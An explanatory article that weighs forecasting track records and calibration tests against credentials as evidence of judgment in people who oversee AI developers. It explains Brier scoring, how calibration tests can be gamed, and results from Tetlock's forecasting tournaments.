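# Forecasting track records and calibration tests as evidence of judgment about AI

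## Why judge AI overseers by their predictions rather than their credentials?

A forecasting track record is the scored history of a person's predictions about events whose outcomes are now known. Some researchers and forecasters think such a record, or a short test of how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right, is better evidence of judgment about artificial intelligence (AI) than degrees, positions and reputation. This view matters most for AI overseers, meaning people with formal power or influence over the risks an AI developer takes, such as company directors, trustees, regulators and official advisers. Overseers have to act before anyone knows what a new system will do, so much of their work is prediction.

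Suppose an AI developer has one empty board seat and two candidates. One is a computer scientist with thirty years of machine learning research, a university chair and a term on a government advisory panel. The other has published nothing on the subject but has spent four years putting probabilities on 200 questions about AI and technology policy. Those forecasts have all been scored, and they were more accurate than those of most people who answered the same questions. Whoever gets the seat will eventually have to vote on whether to release a model after the company's safety staff report an ambiguous test result.

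The researcher can probably read that report closely and see where the test might have missed something. But a list of publications does not show how often the researcher's expectations about AI have come true, or whether the things this person calls "almost certainly safe" turn out to be safe 19 times in 20 or three times in four. The forecaster's 200 scores provide that kind of evidence about the forecaster, but they do not show whether the forecaster could follow the report, would hold out against a determined chief executive, or knows what the law requires of a director. The 200 questions may also differ considerably from the one being voted on. A person can be very good at predicting next year's test results for AI models and have no particular insight into a rare and serious accident.

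### How forecasters keep score

A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. One online commentator predicted that AI would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. To turn this into a forecast question, someone has to write down which published results count and whether the system may use a search engine. Resolving the question means settling it once the outcome is known. Here the answer was no. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, gives the high score as 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

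The commentator's statement carried no probability. A probability forecast does, and that makes it possible to measure how wrong a person was. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who had put 80% on the Humanity's Last Exam prediction would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on it, and someone who had put 10% on it would have scored 0.01. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

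Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 90% to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and states q has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Among other things, it rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

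The leftover term, p(1 − p), depends on the question, not on the forecaster's honesty. It is close to zero when the answer is nearly certain and reaches 0.25 when the question is a coin-flip, so a forecaster can score well by answering easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the extreme example of someone who predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow and has a perfect but worthless hit rate. A score therefore means little until other people have answered the same questions. Forecasting tournaments supply that comparison by having many people give probabilities on one set of questions and scoring them as the questions resolve. For the best-known tournament, which began in 2011, sponsors in the US intelligence community chose more than 200 questions on matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Some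 participants stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year, which is the main reason anyone now considers choosing people by their track records.

### Why vague predictions escape correction

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who helped run the research programme that won that tournament, argue for scoring predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which they wrote with colleagues, points out that most policy disputes rest on predictions about what each option would bring. People tend to word these predictions so that no event could count against them. "All else equal, this might happen" can't be tested, because all else never stays equal outside a laboratory and "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. A director who warns that a release "might" lead to serious misuse can therefore claim good judgment whether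 or not the misuse occurs.

Forecasters can explain away even a clear miss. Tetlock and Mellers describe two standard defences: the predicted event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. In debates about AI, it is unusually easy to claim to have been merely early. A person who predicted human-level AI within five years can say in year six that the trend was right and the date slightly off, and a person who predicted that progress was about to stall can keep postponing the date. This defence is sometimes fair, since somebody who misses by a year may well have understood the technology better than somebody who said "never". But a forecaster who is unsure of the timing can spread probability over several dates beforehand, and will then lose little in scoring if the event comes late. A forecaster who sounded certain is scored on that certainty, even if they later claim to have been unsure.

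The wording of a public claim about AI affects how easily it can be scored. The Humanity's Last Exam prediction needed only a number and a date. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, guessed in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for a particular set of projects at Meta, and specified that autocomplete did not count. Even with that detail, the guess is hard to score because outsiders cannot inspect the code, and "most" could refer to lines written or to lines that survive review. A still looser claim appears on the AI Prophecy Index, a small anonymous website that scores public predictions with the help of AI. The claim is that the national security establishment will become heavily involved in AI development around 2026–2027, and that systems able to outperform PhD-level researchers will trigger this. The site's assessment cites Pentagon contracts with four AI developers.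 These are good evidence of involvement but cannot establish what triggered it, and two fair-minded judges could score the whole claim differently.

Without scores, people judge forecasters by biased impressions. The essay *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* observes that people remember and report their successes more readily than their failures, and that people then use subject expertise and social status as proxies for accuracy. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, complains that pundits who make bold and wrong predictions simply make new ones, and that chief executives can mislead the public about what AI can do because the hype will have faded before anyone holds them to account. It adds that many parties in technology governance have an interest in making one future look likelier than another. An overseeing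 board routinely hears forecasts from the developer's managers, investors and critics, all of whom want something from the board.

Tetlock and colleagues expect scoring to change how people talk as well as whom others believe. Losing one round of a tournament is easy to explain away, but the pressure to reconsider builds over several. They conjecture that people in polarised debates would make more careful claims once they expected a score. Participants in their own project showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, but they had agreed to compete. Professionals with reputations at stake have been warier. For an earlier study, Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 subject experts, and had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation. Eminent people have little to gain from a public score and a good deal to lose, which is a reason to want such scores but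 also to expect resistance to any rule that imposes them.

### What a score leaves out

A better reason than prestige to value credentials is that they can be evidence of knowledge an overseer needs, which a person could lack despite scoring very well on 200 forecasting questions. Forecasters answer questions that somebody else has chosen, but an overseer usually has to work out what to ask. The director in the example has to notice, say, that the safety staff tested the model only in English or stopped the test early, and then ask management about it. That takes knowledge of the technology, and a long research career is reasonable evidence of it. A regulator must know what the statute allows the agency to demand and what a court would strike down. Anyone on a board needs some understanding of how organisations work, including how bad news gets toned down as it passes up from the engineers.

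Tetlock himself concedes that accuracy scores miss a good deal. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that bare probabilities persuade few people, because people want explanations and policymakers want to know what to do now. The early tournaments didn't reward forecasters for asking good questions or explaining their answers well. Karger and colleagues also see a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve. They leave open how best to mix specialists with generalists who have strong forecasting records because, they say, nobody yet knows who will be best at the whole task.

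A good general forecasting record does not necessarily carry over to AI. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026), the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, acknowledges that both typical experts and superforecasters (people whose accuracy put them in roughly the top 2% of a large tournament) have often underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. The chief executive also thinks that forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research reports that lay out the arguments, and writing such reports is work for specialists.

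These points count against replacing credentials with a forecasting score, but much less against asking for both. A degree and a career are evidence that a person can understand the subject, but poor evidence of how far to trust that person's confidence. For that, no other evidence is obviously as good as a scored record. If the board in the example could persuade the researcher to make some forecasts, it would learn something about how well the researcher's confidence matches outcomes, which no reference letter would tell it.

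### Four forms of the proposal

People who want to "judge overseers by their predictions" may have quite different rules in mind. The strictest would bar anyone from the board who hadn't already made a certain number of scored forecasts and met a set standard of accuracy. Today, that rule would exclude the researcher in the example and nearly everyone like them, because few senior scientists, lawyers or officials have ever had their predictions scored. It would favour people who forecast as a hobby or for a living. A candidate who wanted to qualify would need to start forecasting years ahead, since forecasts take time to resolve.

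A one-off calibration test takes only an hour or an afternoon. The candidate answers a set of questions, states a level of confidence in each answer, and learns how well the confidence matched the results. If the answers are already on record, nobody has to wait for events to settle them, so the researcher and the forecaster could both take the test in the same week. But the test provides less evidence than a track record, and that evidence comes from artificial conditions and questions that may have nothing to do with AI.

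Another option is to appoint people as now but require them to post forecasts while in office. Before voting on the release, each director might state a probability that the model will figure in a serious security incident within a year, under a written definition of "serious". This excludes nobody, and the forecasts concern the decisions the directors are responsible for. It also comes closest to what Tetlock and colleagues hope tournaments will do, because a director who has written down 2% cannot later claim to have been worried all along. The record comes too late to help with the appointment, but it could help in deciding whether to renew it.

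The mildest form leaves appointments and formal powers unchanged. A board or an agency would still hear from the same range of people, but would give more weight to those who had been right more often on related questions. Karger and colleagues call for something similar, tournaments that give "louder voices in policy debates" to the most valuable contributors, although for them a valuable contributor may be someone who asks good questions or explains things well. A single official could adopt the practice without changing any rule.

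Requiring overseers to have a forecasting record needs much stronger evidence than consulting good forecasters more. If scores turned out to reveal little about how well people govern, an agency that had only given good forecasters more weight could stop at once, but a company that had required its directors to have a record would already have spent years turning away capable candidates.

### Who has proposed it for AI

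Most efforts so far aim to make track records public and leave readers to decide what to do with them. The forecasting website Metaculus built an early general version, an experimental feature called *Public Figure Predictions*. It collects testable claims that public figures make in the news and shows them beside forecasts from the site's users.

In 2026, advocates of a public tracker for AI proposed to go further and gather the predictions of everyone people might defer to on the subject, including well-known scientists, staff at the leading developers, superforecasters and the writers of influential scenarios. The tracker would draw on existing forecasting platforms, interviews, essays and podcasts. Anyone could submit a prediction, and a moderator would check it before adding it to that person's page. The important change is that the tracker would cover people who never agreed to take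 part, including many of the most influential voices on AI. Vague statements would still be hard to score. Moderators could assign them a precise meaning or give a rough verdict marked as uncertain, but either choice would bring back some of the discretion that scoring was supposed to remove. Advocates also worry that readers would copy whoever ranked first instead of thinking for themselves.

Forethought has sketched an automated version called "reliability tracking". An AI system would compile a person's public statements, then extract and date the factual claims, predictions and promises in them. It would check each kind against what happened and combine the results into ratings that users could inspect. For a vague claim, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. It also proposes separate measures of who deletes old statements and who says anything interesting, so that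 people cannot protect a rating by saying only uninteresting things. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It considers the technology more or less feasible already and expects the harder problems to be social, such as winning users' trust and avoiding lawsuits from people with poor ratings.

Yearly surveys, by contrast, score only volunteers. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* invited anyone to predict the coming year's AI progress. It kept individual answers private by default and offered those who scored well a place on a leaderboard, under their own names if they wished. The organisers want to learn how the pace of AI progress compares with expectations and who predicts it best. They do not intend the forecasts to guide particular decisions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced another round.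 The staff member who resolved the 2025 questions and chose the scoring method stayed anonymous on that year's leaderboard because of those roles. Few overseers are likely to appear on it, because the participants, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, were mainly junior people whom AI Digest reached through its newsletter and posts on X.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to identify "Top AI forecasters" whose views decision-makers could trust. It does this through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI forecasts that it began in 2025. Its chief executive reports that the institute's work has informed leading developers' scaling policies, which set out how a company decides what safeguards it needs as its models grow more capable. In this arrangement, the company consults outside forecasts, but nobody scores its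 directors' own predictions.

No company, law or regulator appears to require the people who oversee AI to show a forecasting record or take a calibration test. In the 2026 comment, the institute's chief executive defended the field against the charge that it had achieved little by listing its influence on developers, government agencies, grant-makers and the press. The list doesn't include any rule requiring overseers to show a record, though such a rule would have been an excellent example. The omission is weak evidence about companies, because the institute keeps much of its work with them confidential, but somewhat better evidence about the law, because a statutory requirement would be public.

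## What does a calibration test measure, and can someone who knows nothing pass it?

In the usual calibration test, a candidate gives the probability that each statement on a list is true. An examiner sorts the statements into bins with similar probabilities and counts how many in each bin were true. If the candidate gave 70% to 40 statements and 28 were true, the candidate was perfectly calibrated in that bin. If only 20 were true, the candidate was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

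The other common version asks for quantities. The candidate gives a low and a high figure for, say, the number of people a company employs, aiming to be 90% sure that the truth lies between them. Out of 50 such ranges, about 45 should contain the true value. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes a method for combining several experts' judgments. Analysts first ask each expert questions from the expert's own field whose answers they can check, then give more weight to the experts who did well.

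Tests like these can expose very large errors. In *Calibration*, a survey of the theory, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote Tetlock's summary of ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists assigned a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists assigned 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. On the version with ranges, a candidate can say that nine of the figures lie between zero and a trillion and the tenth lies between one and two. Nine of the ten ranges will then contain the truth, so the candidate will be perfectly calibrated without having shown any knowledge. An examiner can prevent this by penalising wide ranges, for instance by scoring each range as its width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, where lower scores are better. The yes-or-no version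 has the same weakness, though it is harder to see.

### Calibration is only one part of the Brier score

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To work them out, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one bin. Bin k holds nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, and a share ōₖ of its events happen. Across all N questions, a share ō happen, which is the base rate of the set. Then:

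- calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)²
- discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Calibration error is the gap, within each bin of forecasts, between the probabilities the forecaster stated and how often the events happened. Discrimination is larger when the forecaster separates events that mostly happen from events that mostly don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

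Take 100 events, of which 30 happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 80% on 30 questions, of which 24 happen, 10% on 60 questions, of which 6 happen, and 0% on the last 10, of which none happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the second forecaster's discrimination is

0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.075 + 0.024 + 0.009 = 0.108

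| | Says 30% every time | Says 80%, 10% or 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.108 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.102 |

Both forecasters get the same score on a calibration test. But if the events were security incidents at AI developers, the second forecaster could tell a regulator where to send its inspectors, while the first could only tell it how many incidents to expect in total.

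A badly calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. Someone who says 50% each day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one fails the calibration test, because it always rains on the 75% days and never on the 25% days, but has a better Brier score of 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

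Other people can correct a forecaster's poor calibration. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a listener can read "70%" as "40%" from then on. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed so far after that same forecast removes the loss of accuracy due to miscalibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Nobody can do the same for missing discrimination, because a forecaster who says 30% every day doesn't help the listener tell which days are more likely to be rainy. A board might therefore do better with an overconfident director who can tell dangerous releases from safe ones than with a calibrated one who can't, provided it keeps enough of a record to learn the correction.

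Calibration still matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast as it stands. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider a person who repeatedly takes whatever action is best if the forecast is right. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other fixed response would have served this person better across all the occasions when the forecast was "20%". This holds for any stakes, as long as they are bounded. However, calibrated forecasts can still be too vague to help much.

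### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is proper because a forecaster who believes p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. If the score used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q = 1. Forecasters would then do best by claiming certainty, so the rule would encourage the overconfidence that the test is supposed to detect.

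Many scoring rules are proper, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on a different proper rule. This happens because each rule weights kinds of discrimination differently. An examiner therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

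### How an ignorant forecaster stays calibrated

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test of forecasters in 1982. An examiner who isn't an expert can use it, since it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. Dawid proved that anyone who states the true probabilities will pass in the long run, but it turned out that someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass too.

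Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, then sees whether it rained before announcing the next one. The forecaster must choose these probabilities partly at random. If they followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine whenever it was 50% or more, and the forecasts would never match the frequencies. Randomizing prevents the opponent from knowing each forecast in advance.

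Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out the simplest proof as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who picks the weather and wants the forecaster to look bad. Hart first assumes that the rainmaker has to reveal their strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10%, and announce it. Over enough days, by the law of large numbers, the frequency of rain on days with a given forecast will come close to that forecast. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could reveal.

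The next step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game of this kind, if both players may randomise and one player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, then that player also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. The forecaster can therefore use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather. This seems wrong at first, because inferences of this form usually fail. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. Several journal editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review, saying the result could not be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report.

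The minimax argument shows that a method exists but doesn't specify it. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a crude but explicit one that requires no understanding of the weather. The forecaster says only 25% or 75%, and the test is lenient. At most half of the "25%" events may happen, and at least half of the "75%" events must. The forecaster keeps a tally of how far each label is from meeting its condition. If one label currently meets its condition, the forecaster uses that label. If neither does, the forecaster picks between them at random, favouring the one closer to meeting its condition. With the right odds, the expected worsening of one label's error offsets the expected improvement in the other's whether or not the event happens, and both errors shrink towards zero.

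Hart's version of the method guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ forecasts. It therefore takes about 1,000 forecasts to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and about 8,000 to guarantee at most 5.

### Harder tests have the same flaw

An examiner could also require calibration on particular sets of days, such as even-numbered days or days that follow two wet ones. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that this doesn't help. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can simultaneously pass every check that a computer program could carry out.

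Sandroni then found a much more general argument. It applies to any test that ends after a set number of forecasts and rarely fails a person who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. Suppose the forecaster wins the game against the rainmaker by passing the test. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could state the true probabilities and would probably pass. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a random strategy that will probably pass whatever the weather. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can use this strategy, which exists because the test rarely fails people who state the true probabilities.

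Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended this result to many tests with no fixed time limit, and Eran Shmaya went further the same year. In all these tests, the examiner sees only the forecasts the person made about events as they came up. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem either, according to Foster and Vohra, because a candidate can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski 2015) surveys the literature, which it says began with the discovery that someone who knows only the test can pass it.

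These results don't show that an ignorant forecaster can earn a good Brier score. If the events are fair coin flips, an expert will score about 0.25, and so will someone who knows nothing and always says 50%, so a fixed pass mark of 0.15 would fail them both. Sandroni's argument doesn't cover such a test, because the test can fail a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. To set a fair pass mark, the examiner would need to know beforehand how predictable the events were, and usually only an expert could judge that. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but no use for certifying one alone. This seriously restricts a rule about AI overseers, because requiring them to reach a set Brier score would not be enough.

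### Hypothetical questions and rival forecasters

An examiner can do better by asking for forecasts about things that may never come up. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test in which the forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for the next event after every possible history. In Pomatto's example, the theory covers the colours of future swans. The examiner works out a number n such that the theory gives less than a 1% chance of seeing n white swans in a row and then, at some later point, a black one. The theory fails if this happens, so a true theory will fail less than 1% of the time. An ignorant forecaster may pick at random from a list of theories, but each theory has its own n. If a run of white swans longer than all of these numbers ends with a black swan, the forecaster fails whichever theory they picked.

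This proves only that the charlatan would be caught in some possible futures. Those futures may not occur, and catching the charlatan could take an extremely long time. Olszewski and Sandroni also concede that a charlatan can protect against any finite list of ways the data might arise. No one can write down a complete theory of AI development, but a director could do something similar on a small scale. Before a safety test, the director could write down one probability of a serious incident if the model passes and another if it fails. Only one of the two can be scored, but together they show how informative the director thinks the test is.

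Some other tests can screen out ignorant forecasters if we assume limits on their computing power or on the kinds of processes they are forecasting. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which no fast method is known on ordinary computers. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, have the forecaster name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. That test works if a person can learn the process from data, and the paper shows that it can't work without some such restriction.

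In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) redefine an expert as someone who knows how to find things out, and who may start with no better beliefs than anyone else. Suppose an event is a toss-up, but an expert who runs a pilot study can name the less likely outcome and be wrong only three times in eight. A tester offers the candidate $450 to name the outcome that won't happen, with a $1,000 penalty if it does. An expert expects to lose $375 in penalties, and will accept if the study costs less than $75. A charlatan who thinks the odds are even expects to lose $500 and will decline. But a charlatan who feels sure of the answer will still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan and still attract every expert. Of these models, theirs is probably the closest to an overseer's job, which involves ordering the right investigation more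 often than already knowing the answer.

Comparing forecasters is the most practical remedy. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose grouping occasions by the combination of forecasts that everyone gave, then checking each person's calibration within each group. Suppose one economist gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment in certain months, and another gave 30% for the same months. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if they disagree like this often enough, at least one of them must fail. A person who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, while someone who doesn't will fail in most possible worlds (in a technical sense of "most") if a true expert is also taking the test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test based on reputation can identify which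 of two forecasters is informed within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are so close to the truth that the choice hardly matters.

Both results rely on one of the forecasters knowing the true probabilities, and there may be no such person for questions about advanced AI. In another paper, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when no one is informed, several charlatans working separately can all pass a test meant to identify an informed forecaster. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two charlatans almost never both pass, but some true experts fail it too. So a comparison can show which of two candidates forecast better without showing that either is good enough for the job.

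### An expert can be calibrated and still mislead

A well-informed expert can exploit a calibration test, as a charlatan can. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes such an expert making forecasts for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the subject. The expert cares what the decision-maker does. The decision-maker takes each forecast at face value while the expert's record is calibrated, and the expert faces a heavy penalty if it stops being calibrated.

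Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can pass the test while giving the same forecast on occasions with different true probabilities, as long as the forecast equals their average. Suppose the real chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. The expert can forecast 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days, and 40% on all the others. Rain then follows 60% of the "60%" forecasts (two-thirds of 80% plus one-third of 20%) and 40% of the "40%" forecasts, so the record is perfectly calibrated. But the expert can't exaggerate the probabilities to 100% and 0%, because those forecasts would fail the test.

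A safety adviser could steer a board in this way if the board relies on no other adviser. Suppose the adviser wants releases to go ahead, and the board blocks any release with more than a 15% chance of a serious incident. Of 100 proposed releases, 80 have a true risk of 5% and 20 have a true risk of 30%. If the adviser reported these risks honestly, the board would block the 20 riskier releases. Instead, the adviser says 10% every time, which is the correct average. The board approves all 100 releases and about ten incidents follow, so the adviser looks perfectly calibrated. About six of the ten come from releases that the board would have blocked.

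The Brier score does penalize this, but only slightly. If all 100 releases went ahead, honest forecasts would have an expected score of 0.080 and the blurred ones 0.090. An adviser with a large bonus riding on the releases might accept that difference, and a board with no one to compare the adviser with would not know that 0.080 was possible. A second informed adviser would make the blurring much easier to see. Incidents would occur in about 30% of the releases to which the second adviser gave 30%, three times as often as the first adviser had said.

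The decision-maker in the model is unusually passive. A real board can ask for reasons, read the test reports, and question why every release carries the same risk. But a listener who learns from experience can still be misled. Jain and Perchet also consider a listener who ignores the stated numbers and takes whichever action has worked best so far after each forecast. In one of their examples, the expert gives informative forecasts for half of the time and then swaps the labels. The listener is slow to notice, and the expert earns an average payoff of about 2.5, compared with 2 under the calibration test.

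### What survives in a test taken in one sitting

Examiners need not worry much about candidates who know nothing and randomize their forecasts. The proofs that such candidates can pass assume a long series of forecasts, with the outcome of each known before the next. A candidate who answers 100 questions in an afternoon and gets the results at the end has no earlier results to adjust to, so Foster and Vohra's method is useless. It would also be little help to someone building a public record on AI, because many of those questions take months to resolve. Even with instant feedback, Hart's proof guarantees only that the average error over 200 forecasts will be at most 20 percentage points.

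A simpler trick that works in a single sitting is to give the base rate every time. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that on every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all of one's forecasts with their average never makes the result worse and often makes it better. Suppose the true chances on 100 questions are scattered between a third and two-thirds. A candidate who knows and states each chance exactly will hardly ever use the same number twice, so each bin holds one event. That event either happened or didn't, so the measured error is at least 33 points. A candidate who says 50% to everything has an expected error of about 4 points. Wider bins reduce this unfairness but don't remove it. With four bins of 25 questions, the first candidate's expected error is still about 8 points, through luck alone.

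Hartline and colleagues designed a measure without this defect. It splits the forecasts at a cut-off, adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the results over all possible cut-offs. Forecasters can't expect to improve their score on this measure by misstating their beliefs. But someone who always forecasts the correct base rate is calibrated, so any sound measure of calibration has to give them an error close to zero on a long test.

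A calibration test measures whether people know how much they know. On a quiz where half of the statements are true, someone who has no idea about any of them can pass by answering 50% each time. They aren't cheating, because that answer accurately reports their uncertainty. Knowing how much they know has some value in an overseer, who will often have to admit to being unsure in front of people who sound certain, but it is not evidence that the overseer knows anything about AI.

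A candidate who gives every statement the same probability will do less well if the examiner mixes topics with different base rates and checks calibration on each topic separately. Suppose 10% of the statements on chip exports are true and 50% of those on model capabilities are, with equal numbers of each. A candidate who says 30% throughout will look perfectly calibrated overall but be off by 20 percentage points on both topics. Someone who gets both rates right has at least shown some knowledge of the two subjects. It is simpler still to give every candidate the same questions and report their Brier scores and discrimination alongside their calibration. The candidate who says 30% to everything then gets a Brier score of 0.21, while a better-informed rival gets 0.102.

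## Did forecasting tournaments find a lasting skill, and who has it?

A difference between two candidates' Brier scores on the same questions should matter to a board only if it is likely to last. Even if everyone guessed at random, twenty of every thousand people would finish in the top 2%. Telling skill from luck requires scoring the same people over a long period.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock ran the first large test of this kind over almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The participants were 284 experts, who had insisted on anonymity. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the total as some 28,000 predictions, while CNN Money's *Ditch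 the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361. The second figure is roughly three times the first, so it probably counts each outcome separately.

On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that more elaborate statistical models beat all of them. Knowledge of the subject helped somewhat, since non-experts did even worse, as Collins notes in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

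Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, which is a problem for anyone who picks advisers by reputation. Style of thinking predicted accuracy better than fame did. The least accurate experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, explained events with one big idea. The most accurate, whom he called foxes, drew on many small ideas and doubted their own ability to predict.

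### The tournament that began in 2011

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university-based research teams. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of these volunteers who forecast in both of the first two years. All had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. The project paid them $150 after the first year and $250 after the second, regardless of their accuracy, and listed the best forecasters on a leaderboard.

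IARPA chose the questions, which numbered 199 over those two years. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within a given three months, and another was whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters could revise their answers at any time, and their score on a question was the average of their daily scores. The tournament's version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, double the usual scale, and lower scores are better. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30.

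The project also randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some took an online training course of less than an hour, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the course improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. Others joined online teams of about 15 people, who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. These teams beat people working alone in all four years. Estimates of the margin differ. Kokotajlo quotes 23% from Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, while *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports only a slight advantage for ordinary teams in the second and third years.

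At the end of each year, the project put its superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of forecasters, in elite teams for the following year. These teams did far better than any other group. Using a statistical analysis, researchers attributed more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams to a fall in noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. They had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias.

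### Evidence that the skill lasts

Accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, according to figures that Kokotajlo and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) both take from *Superforecasting*. With that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average one year would be about 1.3 better the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so who would have if the results had been pure luck.

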